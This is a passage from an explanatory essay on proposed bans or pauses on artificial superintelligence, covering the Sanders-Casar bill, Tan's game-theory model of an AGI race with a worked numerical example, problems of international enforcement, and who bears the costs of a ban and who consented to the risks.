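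A pause of a few years is much easier to enforce than a permanent ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus says he could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, but opposes a permanent ban that applies to only one country. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, told the Senate in 2023 that America needed an AI agency.

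### Would rivals keep to a ban?

Countries and companies might break a ban, or refuse to join one, for fear that a rival would build superintelligence first. Even a severe risk of catastrophe might not stop them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, shows why, using a model of two sides already in a race. In the model, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both sides equally, whoever causes it.

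In a simplified version with made-up numbers, AGI is worth 100 to the winner and costs 10 to launch. A launch by either side has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each side loses 1,000.

| What happens | Expected result for one side |
|---|---|
| It launches first | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130 |
| Its rival launches first | −0.2 × 1,000 = −200 |
| Nobody launches | 0 |

A side that expects its rival to launch does better by 70 if it launches first, although both sides would be better off if neither launched. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, that side would get −1,930 by launching first and −2,000 otherwise, which is still a difference of 70. The harm from the catastrophe cancels out because each side suffers it either way.

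In this example, a side will race for any prize above 12.5, but launching is worth the risk only if the prize is above 262.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, the range extends to 2,512.5, so a greater danger widens the range of prizes for which rational rivals launch at an expected loss. Tan concludes that even a serious accident would not stop the race, because it would leave the prize unchanged.

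The cancellation depends on both launches being equally dangerous. If rushing raised one side's risk to 30% while its rival's stayed at 20%, launching first would yield −240, and that side would do better to let the rival go ahead. The result also depends on the rival launching regardless. A side sure that its rival would hold off would do the same, since 0 is better than −130. Tan contrasts his work with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before the race begins and can both hold off if they fear catastrophe more than they value winning.

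The model is therefore a good argument against a ban in one country but a much weaker one against a ban that both sides can verify. Aguirre reaches a similar conclusion in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, arguing that no participant can stop alone and that a government which saw a rival about to win might attack the rival's data centres. Sanders and Casar's bill would pause American companies first and direct the new department to seek agreements abroad. Roll Call reports that some people in the industry objected to pausing American companies first. President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

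Keep The Future Human lists technologies that governments have agreed to limit, including nuclear weapons, weapons in space and the bioengineering of humans. Most countries have not built nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. AI may also be harder to limit because none of these technologies promised trillions of dollars in profit.

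Tan suggests two ways to make racing less attractive. Governments could make a developer liable for the harm to everyone, though nobody could collect damages after an extinction. Alternatively, each rival could promise to share the prize if it wins. In the example above, neither side would gain by launching first if the winner had to give the loser about 44% of the prize. Sharing would therefore make everyone safer, provided the rivals trusted each other to keep the promise.

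### Who would pay, and who was asked

As with any delay, people who are old or incurably ill would lose the most from a ban on AGI. Poor people would lose any benefits of AGI that would have reached them. Investors in AI companies would lose money, while many workers would keep wages they might have lost to AGI.

A failed launch would hurt everyone, including people with no claim on the profits. Some opponents therefore argue that launching AGI is an act of aggression, because those launching it put billions of people's lives at risk without asking most of them. Even an AI that perfectly obeyed its owners would give them enormous power over people who reject their values, because, unlike human subordinates, it would never rebel or quit.

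One objection is that the same reasoning would have condemned the steam engine, which changed the lives of millions of people who had no say in it and made their descendants far richer. The comparison holds for lost jobs and changed customs but not for extinction, which leaves no descendants to benefit. Someone who thinks AGI carries only ordinary risks will therefore find the charge of aggression absurd, but someone who takes Ord's one-in-ten estimate seriously may not.

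The evidence on public opinion is limited but fairly clear. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published with its 2025 statement, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. But the institute campaigns for a ban, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned a cure for a parent's dementia.

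A ban would also affect people who never consented to it, though this objection carries less weight because most moral traditions treat exposing people to a new danger as worse than failing to rescue them from an existing one. A woman in Malawi with a cancer that AGI might have cured has no say in the decisions of either Congress or OpenAI. But a government that banned AGI partly for her sake would have good reason to fund the narrow AI and clinics that could still help her.
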